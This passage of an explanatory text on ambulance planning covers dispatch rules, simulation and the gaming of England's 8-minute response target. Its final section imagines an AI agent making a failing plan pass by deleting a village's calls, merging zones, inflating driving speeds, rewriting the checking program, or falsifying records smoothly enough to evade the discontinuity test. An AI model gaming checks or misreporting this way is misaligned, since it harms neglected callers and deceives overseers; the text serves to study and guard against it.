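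Village's ambulance is away so often because the rule is to send the nearest free ambulance. The next table shows the effect of changing only that rule, with both stations left where they are. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a quarter of the calls from City and Town are urgent and that City's ambulance always helps Village when Village's own is out.

| When Village's ambulance may go to City or Town | Village's ambulance free | Village calls with no ambulance left | Urgent City and Town calls with none left | Other City and Town calls with none left |
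|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any call, if City's is out | 80.1% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Urgent calls only, if City's is out | 91.5% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 38.9% |
| Never | 96.8% | 1.3% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

Under the last rule, nearly two in five urgent callers in City and Town would have to rely on the neighboring service. A planner who looked only at 9-minute coverage would still prefer this rule. An ambulance from Village takes more than 9 minutes to reach City, so keeping it at home raises Village's coverage without lowering City's. The middle rule protects Village almost as well and also helps urgent callers in City, because minor calls no longer take the last ambulance.

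McLay and Mayorga (2013), in *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity*, use optimization to choose the dispatch rule. They model dispatch as a Markov decision process, in which an action is selected for every state, accounting for its effect on later calls. Patients differ in location and priority, and the model adds one of four equity constraints, two for fairness to patients and two for fairness to the ambulances and their crews. They formulate the problem as a linear program and compare the policies that the four constraints produce in an ambulance example.

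A linear program suits this task because its variables can be long-run shares of time. If $x_{sa}$ is the share of time the service spends in state $s$ while following dispatch choice $a$, and $g_i(s,a)$ is 1 when that choice would get an ambulance to zone $i$ in time, a floor on timely service is one linear constraint per zone:

$$\sum_s \sum_a g_i(s,a)\, x_{sa} \ge \text{minimum share for zone } i$$

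Fairness to patients and fairness to crews can conflict. City's crew is busy about 39% of the time under all three rules in the table, but as Village's cover improves, the workload of its crew falls from 20% to 8% and then to 3%, which makes the two crews' workloads more unequal.

The best policy can also be hard to follow. Albert (2022), in *A mixed-integer programming model for identifying intuitive ambulance dispatching policies*, points out that optimal choices depend on which ambulances are busy and may not reduce to simple rules. If the county required Village's ambulance to be free 95% of the time, the optimizer could meet that requirement exactly by sending it to some urgent calls in City and refusing others at random. No dispatcher could defend that to a caller, so it is worth accepting a slightly worse score to use the restricted policies that Albert's model searches for.

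### Simulating a regional service

A simulation can include details that the hypercube equations leave out. De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment*, built one for the Italian province of Rieti, a mountainous area with about 150,000 people, a third of them in the city of Rieti. The province has 13 ambulances at 12 bases. The program generates calls based on patterns in the 2023 records and follows each ambulance through preparation, the drive, treatment, the trip to hospital and any wait there to hand over the patient. De Santis and colleagues cite a review in which 78% of studies ignored preparation time, which makes every response look faster than it is, and 47% ignored time at the hospital, which makes ambulances look free when they are not.

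They ran 30 simulated years for each arrangement. For urgent calls, the simulation closely matched the real service at 30 minutes (86.0% reached, against 86.4% in the records) but overestimated the share reached within 20 minutes (66.7% against 61.6%). That error is larger than the effect of most of the changes they tested. Comparisons between arrangements can still be valid if the error affects all of them alike, but not if it is concentrated in the mountain villages. The published checks do not compare response times place by place, so they cannot rule this out.

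| Change | Urgent calls reached within 20 min | Urgent calls reached within 60 min |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.72% | 99.14% |
| Add an ambulance at the fire station in the city of Rieti | 74.35% | 99.37% |
| Add an ambulance at the fire station in Posta | 67.34% | 99.18% |
| Move one of the two ambulances at Rieti's base to the city's fire station | 68.73% | 98.83% |

De Santis and colleagues recommend putting the extra ambulance in the city. A maximal covering model would probably give the same answer, because both methods count calls and Posta's base handles less than 4% of them. An ambulance in Posta might greatly shorten the wait in a few remote places, but a figure for the whole province can't show that.

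Moving an existing ambulance would get help to some 210 more callers within 20 minutes, out of about 10,400 urgent calls a year. But the number who wait over an hour would rise from about 90 to about 120, which the 20-minute figure does not show. The study does not report where those callers live, but the same simulation runs could be used to find out, because the simulation places every call on the map.

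Simulation is too slow to replace the optimizer. Thirteen ambulances can be assigned to 12 bases in about 2.5 million ways, and each would need its own set of runs. Planners therefore use simulation to test a short list of plans.

### Sharing time between plans

The short list often contains several plans that score almost equally well but neglect different places. Jagtenberg and Mason (2020), in *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*, argue that choosing one of them permanently is arbitrary, and propose alternating. If the service spends a share $\lambda_c$ of its time in plan $c$, and $u_{ic}$ is the chance of timely help in zone $i$ under that plan, they choose the shares that maximize the Bernoulli-Nash product of long-run chances:

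$$\text{maximize } \prod_i \Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\, u_{ic}\Big)^{d_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c \lambda_c = 1,\ \lambda_c \ge 0$$

where $d_i$ is the zone's share of demand. With one ambulance that can cover only one of City, Town and Village at a time, the best shares equal the shares of calls, so it spends 80% of its time in City, 15% in Town and 5% in Village. Coverage falls from 80% to 66.5%, and a caller in Village has a 5% chance of timely help instead of none.

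Testing took far less effort in the Dutch province of Utrecht. An earlier version of the study, in Jagtenberg's thesis, placed 19 ambulances to serve 217 postcodes. A search moved one ambulance at a time and tested each arrangement by simulating 5,000 hours of operation. It produced 11 good plans, and the best mixture used four of them.

| Mixture | Calls reached in time | Bernoulli-Nash product |
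|---|---|---|
| Best single plan | 91.00% | 0.8337 |
| Same plan for 99.92% of the time, a second for 0.08% | 91.00% | 0.8390 |
| Same plan for 87% of the time, a second for 13% | 90.99% | 0.8484 |
| Four plans, for 19%, 20%, 24% and 38% of the time | 90.74% | 0.8525 |

The full mixture loses about 26 timely responses in every 10,000 calls, and using the second plan 13% of the time brings most of the improvement for almost no loss. The second row is a reason for caution, because using another plan 0.08% of the time, or seven hours a year, brings more than a quarter of the total improvement in the product. Such a small change can have this effect only if some postcodes had almost no chance of timely help under the single plan. The product rises sharply when a chance goes from near zero to slightly above it, even though residents of those postcodes would hardly notice the difference.

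Alternating between plans is useful only when no single plan offers a good compromise. Spending half the time in P1 and half in P3 gives average waits of 7.5 minutes in City, 10 in Town and 18.5 in Village. P2 gives 6, 11 and 18, and covers 80 calls, compared with an average of 47.5 under alternation. *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare* (Lodi, Olivier and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. If the planner can blend any two plans into one, and the benefits blend in the same proportion, alternating can't make the result fairer. It can help with ambulances because a station is either open or closed.

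### Limiting how much changes each day

Jagtenberg and Mason's method sets the shares of time but not the order of the plans, and some changes of plan would require many crews to move overnight. Lodi and colleagues add a limit. Their model plans a fixed number of rounds, such as 30 days, and lets at most $r$ ambulances change base between one day and the next. If $x_j(t)$ is the number of ambulances at base $j$ on day $t$, the limit is

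$$\sum_j |x_j(t+1) - x_j(t)| \le 2r$$

The 2 appears because each move changes the number of ambulances at two bases. A zone counts as covered on a given day if enough ambulances for its population are within reach, and every day's plan must cover a minimum share of the zones. The model minimizes the gap between the zones covered most often and least often over the month. It was applied to Utrecht, with 217 zones and 18 bases, and to invented cases.

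A limit on daily ambulance moves can rule out the mixture of plans that would otherwise be best. In one example, 12 ambulances share four bases and only one may move each day. Without that limit, the best mixture uses four plans for one day each, with 3-3-3-3, 4-2-3-3, 2-4-3-3 and 3-3-2-4 ambulances at the bases. The last three are each one move from the first but two moves from one another, so the service would have to return to 3-3-3-3 between them, which changes the mixture. The researchers' algorithm first finds the best mixture without the limit, then checks whether its plans can form a valid sequence. If they can't, it rules out that set of plans and tries others. This was orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole problem directly.

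Choosing the fairest plan each day doesn't work either. Lodi and colleagues describe three people and one ambulance with three possible sites. The first site gives one person a tiny benefit and the others nothing. Each of the other two sites gives that same person half a unit and a different one of the others a full unit. Alternating between the second and third sites gives everyone an average of half a unit per day. But the first site has the smallest gap between people's benefits on any one day, so a planner who looks only one day ahead would choose it every day, leaving everyone with almost nothing.

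Perfect equality can take impractically long to reach. In another of their examples, two parties reach exactly equal benefits only after 1,109 rounds, or about three years of daily changes, but the difference is down to 0.1% after 15 rounds.

### The caller on a bad day

Lodi and colleagues assume that it makes sense to add up benefits from different rounds. That is reasonable for a neighborhood, whose residents call all year, but most individuals call rarely. If a patient dies because the ambulance was elsewhere that day, better coverage on other days doesn't compensate them.

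The objection supports a minimum standard of service for every zone each day, rather than a fixed plan. A fixed plan leaves the same place poorly covered every day. Before anyone knows when an emergency will happen, full cover on half of all days gives a zone the same chance of timely help as half cover every day, and alternating plans spreads that chance more evenly among zones. The minimum in Lodi and colleagues' model limits how many zones go without cover on any day, but not how poorly served a zone can be. A county could add that limit by alternating only between plans that keep every zone's wait under 20 minutes.

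### A test procedure

The planner should test the optimizer's choice together with the plans that scored closest to it and the plan now in use. The simulation should use the same calls for every plan, so that differences between plans are not due to luck. It should also apply the dispatch rules that staff actually follow. Before trusting the results, the planner should check that the simulation reproduces real response times in each part of the district as well as overall.

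The next step is to report results for each zone, which requires a lot of simulated time. Estimating a 70% on-time rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 calls, and a zone with 4 calls a year would need 80 simulated years to produce them. The Utrecht study counted postcodes with no simulated calls as perfectly served, which gave the best possible score to the places a fairness test should examine. A quicker method is to pause the simulation at random moments and calculate how long an ambulance would take to reach each zone, whether or not anyone there has called.

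The report should give the spread of each zone's waits as well as the mean. On the Ontario survival curve, a cardiac arrest patient who waits 8 minutes has a 5.9% chance of survival. If half of patients wait 4 minutes and half wait 12, the mean wait is still 8 minutes, but average survival is 8.6%. *Estimating the Probability Distribution of Travel Times for Urban Emergency Service Systems* extended the hypercube model to calculate the distribution of travel times, on the grounds that planners need it to relate their decisions to damage and loss of life.

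The planner should then vary demand, because a test at normal demand can miss the conditions in which the choice of objective matters most. If calls double in the two-ambulance example, Village's ambulance is free only 60% of the time under the nearest-ambulance rule, down from 80%. If it never leaves for City or Town, it is still free 94% of the time. Jagtenberg found a related pattern when varying how busy ambulances were. Plans that maximized total coverage and plans that maximized the product were very similar when the service reached at least 80% of people in time, but differed more below that level.

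Finally, the planner compares the ranking of plans in the simulation with the optimizer's ranking. Suppose every zone's nearest ambulance is out 30% of the time, and the next one takes longer to arrive, as in this table:

| | City | Town | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2, nearest ambulance / next nearest | 6 / 8 min | 11 / 14 min | 18 / 21 min |
| P3, nearest ambulance / next nearest | 10 / 14 min | 12 / 16 min | 12 / 40 min |
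| P2, mean wait in operation | 6.6 min | 11.9 min | 18.9 min |
| P3, mean wait in operation | 11.2 min | 13.2 min | 20.4 min |

On the map, P3 is the maximin choice because it reaches Village in 12 minutes. In operation, its mean wait is longer than P2's in all three places. But P3 gets help to Village within 15 minutes 70% of the time, which P2 never does, so the county has to decide whether a usually short wait is worth the risk of a 40-minute one. If a reversal like this appears, the planner should add backup times to the objective, solve the model again and test the new plan on calls that weren't used to choose it, because the best of many simulated plans may rank first partly by chance.

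## How fairness targets are gamed, and how gaming is detected

Gaming means improving a measured score without improving what it was meant to represent, or while harming it. A simulation tests a plan before anyone has a reason to game the score. Once the plan is running, a government or county board may judge managers by that score, and managers can often raise it without serving people better. One of the best-documented cases in emergency services is England's 8-minute ambulance target.

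### The 8-minute target

Regional organizations called trusts run England's ambulances as part of the National Health Service (NHS). Bevan and Hamblin (2009) recount in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the trusts began sorting emergency calls into three categories in the late 1990s: A for those that might be immediately life-threatening, B for other serious calls and C for the rest. The government told every trust to reach 75% of its category A calls within 8 minutes by March 2001. Only three of the 32 trusts met the target that year.

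In 2002 the government made the target a central part of its star ratings, which gave each trust a public score of zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got zero stars. The government publicly named these trusts as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs.

| | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
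| Trusts reaching 75% of category A calls within 8 min (main target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Lowest share of category A calls reached within 8 min by any trust | 42% | 57% | 67% | 56% | 68% |
| Trusts reaching 75% of category B and C calls within 8 min (no target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusts reaching 95% of category B and C calls within 14 min (urban) or 19 min (rural) (minor target) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

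By 2004–05, 26 of the 31 remaining trusts met the main target. Service improved where the ratings rewarded it but hardly at all elsewhere. The number of trusts meeting the minor target for less urgent calls fell, although the last figure covers only category B for half of the year.

Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same 8-minute target without public ratings, and all three were still reaching fewer than 60% of category A calls in time in 2005–06. When the Welsh service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered the required share of calls to 65% and then to 60%. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that English trusts improved because failure damaged their reputations. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of reputation from other causes, because English managers also risked losing their jobs over poor ratings and auditors found the Welsh service badly run. Lack of money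 doesn't explain the Welsh results well, since Wales spent more per head than rural English services and still performed worse.

### What inspectors proved and what staff alleged

The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS at the time, found that staff in one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of more than 8 minutes to less than 8. It then reanalyzed the records of every English ambulance trust and found such corrections at about a third of them. According to Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003), the inspectors blamed loose guidelines, poor understanding of the software, simplistic targets and fear.

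Staff can also improve the score by changing which calls count. Suppose a trust has 100 category A calls and reaches 70 of them in time. It could raise its score to 75% by falsifying five response times. It could also reach about 75% by moving seven of the late calls to category B afterwards, which leaves 70 out of 93, or by defining category A more broadly to include 20 less serious calls that it reached quickly, which makes 90 out of 120.

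Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified late calls, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. Stronger evidence came in 2006, when whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service and an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times* quotes the auditors as saying that the main problem in Staffordshire, the West Country and the West Midlands was that staff had reclassified calls to match the response time achieved. So reclassification happened in several places, but nobody has shown that it was as common as staff alleged.

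The evidence on broad definitions is harder to interpret. Each trust decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, or category A, and the share of emergency calls put in that category varied fivefold between trusts. The variation lasted from 2001 to 2005, so trusts must have been applying different standards. That doesn't prove any of them were cheating, because a cautious trust might also put many calls in category A.

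Bevan and Hamblin also report allegations, without citing proof, that some trusts had moved ambulances from rural areas to densely populated ones, where they could reach most calls within 8 minutes. Such a move would have been a logical response to the target, since a maximal covering model would produce the same relocation. It would not have required anyone to falsify a record. Bevan and Hamblin doubt that the people who set the target would have accepted the move.

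The longer limit for 95% of category A calls was supposed to prevent such neglect. But in the running example, P1 meets both targets however long Village waits, because it reaches 95 of 100 calls within 8 minutes.

### The discontinuity test

To find altered times, the inspectors looked at how many calls had each response time. In accurate records, the number of calls declines gradually as response times get longer, with some random variation. There is no reason for a sudden drop at 8 minutes. If staff change times such as 8:20 to 7:50, the records will contain too few calls just over 8 minutes and too many just under.

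The test has three steps:

1. Count the category A calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00 and fit a straight line to the counts. The inspectors used a regression weighted by the number of calls.
2. Extend the line to predict how many calls should have taken between 8:01 and 9:00, with a 95% prediction interval to allow for chance.
3. Compare the prediction with the number of calls actually recorded in that minute.

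Suppose a large service recorded about 60 calls with a response time of 7:01, falling steadily to about 55 at 8:00, a total of 3,450. The line predicts about 3,150 calls between 8:01 and 9:00. If the counts vary only by chance, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2,700 to 3,600. The service recorded only 2,550, because staff entered 600 late calls as taking less than 7 minutes. That number is below the interval, so an inspector would investigate. In most of the trusts where the real inspectors judged the discontinuity significant, the recorded number fell outside the interval.

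Small services are harder to check. With a tenth as many calls and the same share altered, the interval would run from about 180 to 450, so the 255 recorded calls would fall inside it. An inspector could combine several years of records if staff had behaved the same way throughout.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how many calls staff altered. If they had entered the 600 late calls as taking between 7:56 and 8:00, those calls would have fallen in the minute used for the prediction. The fitted line would then slope upward and predict more than 7,000 calls for the next minute. The test would still detect a problem, but the gap would be more than 4,000 calls, even though staff had altered only 600.

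A discontinuity can have causes other than altered times. In one service, staff often entered times by hand to the nearest minute, so the records had a spike at every whole minute. The inspectors attributed this to bad record-keeping. Moving late calls to category B would also leave too few category A calls just after 8 minutes, but without the surplus before 8 minutes that altered times produce. The test can't detect a broad definition of category A or the transfer of an ambulance out of a village, because neither necessarily affects the counts around the limit.

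### Goodhart's law

The inspectors estimated that altered response times raised a trust's score by at most 6 percentage points. The gains were often much larger, so altered times can't explain most of the improvement. London, for example, rose from 40% to 75.1%, which Bevan and Hamblin attribute to a service improvement plan. But the 6-point limit doesn't include reclassified calls or differences in definition, which Bevan and Hamblin find more troubling. Many ambulances probably did arrive sooner, but we can't tell from the records exactly how much sooner.

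The government justified the target by estimating that it could save up to 1,800 people under 75 a year from dying of heart attacks. Part of the medical case came from Scottish records of cardiac arrests between 1991 and 1998. Among patients reached within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that reaching them within 8 or 5 minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%.

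Bevan and Hamblin apply Goodhart's law to this estimate. The economist Charles Goodhart observed of British money supply targets that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The Scottish relationship between speed and survival came from records that nobody had a strong reason to falsify. Under the target, a trust could improve its recorded times by editing them, without saving any lives. The law also applies when the records are accurate. A trust that moves an ambulance from Village to City reaches more people within 8 minutes, but the overall gain in survival depends on what happens to callers in Village, which the target doesn't count.

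Pressure to meet the 8-minute target also affected work that the target didn't measure. *Performance measurement and the UK emergency ambulance service* (Wankhade, 2011) is based on 72 interviews conducted between 2006 and 2008, mostly in one large trust in the north of England. Managers there described cancelling staff training and sending the staff out on calls to meet the target. Checking response times would not reveal this lost training.

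### Sending more vehicles than needed

Until 2008, the clock started once the call handler had established where the caller was and what was wrong, and trusts applied this rule differently. The government then changed the rule so that the clock started when the call reached the control room. This made the times more comparable, but it also gave trusts a reason to send a vehicle before knowing whether the patient needed one.

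When the National Audit Office published *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017), the NHS divided the most urgent calls into Red 1, such as cardiac arrest, and Red 2, such as stroke. Both had the 8-minute target, although most Red 2 patients gained no clinical benefit from help arriving that fast. The auditors found that trusts were dispatching vehicles before finding out what was wrong. Some also sent several vehicles to one patient and called off those least likely to arrive first. In 2015–16 trusts called off dispatched vehicles about 3.7 million times and made 6.6 million face-to-face attendances. The share of incidents in which vehicles were called off ranged from 4% to 46% across trusts.

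Some patients need more than one vehicle. But an unnecessary vehicle can't answer other calls while it is on its way, and the auditors warned that less urgent patients could wait longer as a result. In the earlier example with two ambulances, sending both to a caller in City would leave none for Village.

Trusts could also stop the clock by sending a car or motorbike. A paramedic on a motorbike with a defibrillator may save the life of a patient in cardiac arrest, but a stroke patient needs to be taken to a specialist unit. A motorbike can't take them there, so the clock would stop while they were still waiting for an ambulance.

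The auditors also showed that typical response times are a poor guide to the longest waits. In the East Midlands, half of Red calls got a response within 10 minutes 38 seconds, and 99% got one within about 35 minutes. The South Western trust was faster on the first measure, at 7 minutes 26 seconds, but slower on the second, at about 45 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the South Western trust was testing a scheme that gave it extra time to assess most calls. The auditors recommended that trusts publish "tail breaches", cases where the patient waited far longer than the target.

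### The standards since 2017

England replaced the 8-minute target in 2017. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* explains that the clock now stops when the most appropriate response arrives, rather than the first. If a patient outside the top category needs transport, only a vehicle that can carry them stops the clock. This removes much of the reward for sending a motorbike to a stroke patient.

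The new standards limit the mean response time and the 90th centile, the time within which 90% of patients get a response. The table compares these limits with the July 2026 results in NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026).

| Category | Standard for the mean | Mean, July 2026 | Standard for the 90th centile | 90th centile, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (life-threatening) | 7 min | 8 min 0 s | 15 min | 14 min 23 s |
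| 2 (emergency) | 18 min | 29 min 49 s | 40 min | 60 min 39 s |
| 3 (urgent) | none | 1 h 51 min | 2 h | 4 h 20 min |
| 4 (less urgent) | none | 2 h 25 min | 3 h | 5 h 37 min |

Ambulances have not met the 7-minute standard for Category 1 since April 2021, though they have met the 15-minute standard every month since December 2024. The government has set easier temporary goals for Category 2. According to NHS Providers, the goal is an average of 25 minutes in 2026/27, returning to 18 minutes in 2028/29. HSJ's *Trusts expect to miss emergency care target* reports that four of England's ten ambulance trusts expect to miss the headline target for 2026/27.

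When the target is a mean, staff have little reason to alter times near a limit. Under the old target, changing 8:05 to 7:59 turned a failure into a success, but in a service with 1,000 calls it lowers the mean by only 0.006 seconds. Changing a 60-minute wait to 10 minutes lowers the mean by 3 seconds, so anyone who wants to cheat now gains most by altering the longest waits. Such changes would not create a break at any particular time, so the discontinuity test probably wouldn't detect them.

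The new standards also do little for a place like Village. If every call in the running example were in Category 1, P1 would meet both standards, with a mean of 6.45 minutes and a 90th centile of 8. Under P1, Village could wait as long as 36 minutes before the mean reached 7. P2 gets help to Village 7 minutes sooner than P1, but its mean of 7.35 minutes would fail the standard, so a manager who wanted to pass would have to choose P1.

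### Gaming each type of fairness term

The English targets were coverage targets with a loose minimum. A fairness term can be gamed in the same ways, because someone still has to decide which calls and places count and when the clock stops. It can also be gamed through the choice of zone boundaries.

Maximin depends only on the worst-served zone, so the easiest way to game it is to remove that zone from the data. Without Village, the longest wait under P1 is Town's 8 minutes, and maximin selects P1 instead of P3. A manager could justify leaving Village out by claiming that it had too few calls to measure reliably, or that it should be exempt as unreachable. That exemption is reasonable for the cabin, which is 40 minutes away under every plan, but not for Village, because P3 reaches it in 12 minutes.

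Merging is less obvious than removal, because every call stays in the data. Suppose the county combines Town and Village into one zone and judges it by its mean response time. Under P1, Town's 15 calls wait 8 minutes and Village's 5 wait 25, so the new zone's mean is

$$\frac{15 \times 8 + 5 \times 25}{20} = 12.25 \text{ minutes}$$

P1 now passes a 20-minute floor, although no ambulance has moved and callers in Village still wait 25 minutes. The table shows how the merger affects four rules. The Gini coefficient counts each zone equally, while coverage still counts each call.

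| Rule | P1's score with three zones | P1's score after the merger | Plan chosen with three zones | Plan chosen after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (longest zone mean) | 25 min | 12.25 min | P3 | P3 |
| 20-minute floor, then coverage | fails | passes | P2 | P1 |
| Lowest Gini coefficient | 0.351 | 0.210 | P4 | P4 |
| Welfare function with α = 2 (lower is better) | 4.88 | 4.33 | P2 | P1 |

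The merger reverses the choice under the floor and the welfare function. Maximin still selects P3, but its lead over P1 shrinks from 13 minutes to 15 seconds. A county could easily decide that 15 seconds isn't worth the slower service in City. P2 now has the longest zone mean of the three, at 12.75 minutes, even though it serves Village better than P1 does.

Because a floor gives no credit for service better than its limit, waits tend to bunch just inside the limit. This breaks no rule, but residents who expected to wait 20 minutes only in the worst case will find that such waits are normal. The recorded times can also bunch when the actual waits do not, as happened in England.

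The rule for stopping the clock matters just as much. England's old rules allowed an approved first responder, such as a firefighter or police officer, to stop it. If a trained volunteer with a defibrillator lived in Village, P1 could meet a 20-minute floor with the ambulance still 25 minutes away. The volunteer would help a patient in cardiac arrest, perhaps more than moving an ambulance could, but would do little for a patient who needs surgery, even though the score would improve. The county could count first responders only for some types of call, or set separate floors for the first responder and the ambulance.

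A manager can lower the Gini coefficient by slowing responses in City (levelling down) or by drawing coarser zones. After the merger, P1's coefficient is 0.210, lower than the 0.229 that P2 had with three zones. If the county treated the whole district as one zone, every plan's coefficient would be zero. An honest change of definition can also lower the coefficient. Starting the clock 2 minutes earlier for every call would reduce P1's coefficient from 0.351 to 0.303.

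Welfare functions have settings that few people outside the planning office will check. A county could keep its published α of 2 and still switch from P2 to P1 by moving the zero point from 30 to 60 minutes.

### Fixing the definitions

The most direct protection is to set the zones, call types and clock rules before anyone knows which plan they favor. England has moved in this direction. NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) requires every service to use the same nationally approved questions to identify the most urgent calls, and refers to a single set of rules for starting and stopping the clock. This leaves less room for a fivefold spread like the one local definitions allowed, although call handlers still have to interpret what frightened callers tell them.

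Zone boundaries are harder to fix permanently, because there can be good reasons to merge zones. Village makes so few calls that its average can change a lot from year to year, and adding Town's calls makes the average steadier. The county could allow mergers but apply the floor to each zone's 90th centile instead of its mean. In the merged zone, a quarter of the calls come from Village, so the 90th centile under P1 is 25 minutes and the plan fails the 20-minute floor. This check detects the poor service to Village only while Village makes more than a tenth of its zone's calls. If the zone also included City, Village would make 5% of the calls and the 90th centile would be 8 minutes.

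A stronger rule is to calculate the expected response time to each inhabited square kilometer from the positions of the ambulances, as in the simulation test. Villages then can't be left out for lack of data, and redrawing the zones has no effect. But the result depends on estimated driving times and on whether the ambulances are where the plan puts them.

### Independent records

Gaming is easier when the people being measured also keep the records. The 2006 audit found that some trusts had not started the clock when the call came in, and others had not synchronized their control room clocks with their paramedics' clocks. Afterwards, the government required trusts to get approval before changing the computer systems that recorded response times.

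A vehicle's satellite position would be a useful second record if control-room staff couldn't edit it. An auditor could compare it with the reported arrival times for a random sample of calls, including those far from any limit. This would catch an altered 60-minute wait that the discontinuity test would miss. But the satellite record shows only when the vehicle stopped, and the crew may still have to find the right door and climb several flights of stairs. It also can't show whether a call was in the right category.

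### Paired outcome measures

Another check is to compare response times with the outcome they are supposed to improve. Bevan and Hamblin suggest using the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts start beating again. If a trust reports better response times but this share doesn't improve, someone should ask how the trust achieved them. The government introduced clinical indicators alongside the 8-minute target in April 2011 (National Audit Office, 2011).

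Such a comparison can only be a reason to investigate, as the later audit shows. Between 2011–12 and 2015–16, the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts were beating on arrival at hospital rose from 23% to 28%, while performance against the response time targets got worse. Better treatment can raise survival even when ambulances are slower, so the two measures can diverge without any cheating. The auditors also couldn't compare trusts, because ambulance services and hospitals recorded outcomes inconsistently. A place like Village has too few cardiac arrests for its survival rate to be informative.

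Outcome measures can also be gamed. Bevan and Hamblin cite research which found that publishing death rates after heart surgery in New York State gave hospitals and surgeons an incentive to turn away the most difficult patients. One of England's indicators is the survival rate among patients whom crews tried to resuscitate. A service could raise it by not trying to resuscitate the patients least likely to survive. Counting every cardiac arrest that crews attend would remove that incentive, but would also include patients who were already beyond help.

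### Audits and their consequences

Outside audits found most of the proven gaming in England, but they didn't reliably stop it. In 2002 and 2003, inspectors had already found that at least three of the organizations criticized in 2006 were deliberately altering response times. They had also named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders. Between April 2005 and July 2006, its control-room staff manually altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls and nearly 90 category B calls. The practice continued even though the service had changed its leadership at least twice since the first finding.

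Bevan and Hamblin fault the government for leaving the star ratings open to gaming after it knew about the problem. They don't recommend removing the consequences attached to the ratings, because targets without consequences had achieved little in the rest of the United Kingdom. In their view, a measure that nobody has a reason to game is unlikely to change how a service behaves, so whoever attaches consequences to a score should build in checks from the start. For a county with a coverage floor, that would mean paying an outside auditor to sample the raw records each year and deciding in advance how to treat a score the auditor can't confirm.

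## What changes when the optimizer is an AI agent

A location solver searches a fixed set of plans. If the county tells it to maximize coverage under a 20-minute limit, it rejects P1, where Village's wait exceeds the limit, and returns P2. It can't alter the response times, the zones or the limit to make P1 acceptable.

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking many steps with tools, such as running code or editing data. Suppose the county gives an agent the same instructions, along with the call records and permission to edit the planning files. The agent could then get P1 accepted in several ways without helping anyone in Village:

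| What the agent changes | How P1 passes the 20-minute limit |
|---|---|
| The data | It deletes Village's calls as too few to be reliable, so the longest wait is Town's 8 minutes. |
| The categories | It merges Town and Village into one zone with a mean wait of 12.25 minutes. |
| The model | It raises the assumed driving speed by a quarter, which cuts a 25-minute drive to 20. |
| The test | It rewrites the checking program to skip zones with fewer than ten calls. |
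| The situation | It redirects Village's callers to a telephone nurse, so their waits no longer enter the records. |

Some of these edits can be legitimate. The assumed driving speeds may be too low, and planners have good reasons to merge very small zones, so the county can't forbid all such edits. It has to find out whether each one made the files more accurate or only made P1 pass.

### Solver, ambulance trust and agent

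Staff at English ambulance trusts altered times and reclassified calls under the 8-minute target. An AI agent with permission to edit times and classify calls resembles a trust more than a solver. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a related comparison between designing AI systems and writing contracts. Both require people to turn their goals into terms that someone can implement, and the terms never capture the goals completely.

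| | Location solver | Ambulance trust | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Only the plan | The plan, the records and the categories of calls | Anything its tools and permissions reach |
| What ties it to the score | The program ranks plans by it | Managers' jobs and reputations | Its instructions, and training that rewarded high scores |
| What happens at a constraint | It discards every plan that breaks the constraint | Staff meet it, miss it or misreport it | It meets the constraint, reports failure or finds a way around |
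| How others can check it | Recalculate the result | Audits, whistle-blowers and statistical tests | Logs, and repeated runs with one condition changed |

An agent that falsified response times could be harder to catch than an ambulance trust. With access to the records, it could rewrite a year of response times and keep their distribution smooth, so inspectors would find nothing with their discontinuity test. Whistle-blowers prompted the English audit of 2006, but a single agent has no colleagues who might report it.

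In other ways an agent is easier to study. The county can record every command the agent runs, and can give it the same task a hundred times and change one detail, such as whether it can edit the zone boundaries. No inspector could rerun a year at an ambulance trust to see what its managers would have done without the target.

### What happens to anything the objective leaves out

An agent can neglect Village without altering any records. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a person who cares about $L$ features of the world, called attributes, but gives a robot an objective that includes only $J < L$ of them. The robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective's value.

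The state of the world is a list of attribute values, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The person's true utility, $U(s)$, increases with every attribute, and the robot's objective increases with each attribute it includes. Limited resources impose the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $k$ has a lowest possible value, $b_k$. The robot keeps optimizing until its objective is as high as these limits allow.

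Under these assumptions, if the world settles at some final state $s^*$, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every attribute } k \text{ that the objective omits}$$

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective counts. This would increase its score, so the state could not have been final.

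An attribute at its minimum may still be acceptable. If the worst possible ambulance service still reached everyone in 12 minutes, there would be little cause for concern. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. The conditions are that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The person's utility then ends up below any given level, whatever optimization method the robot uses.

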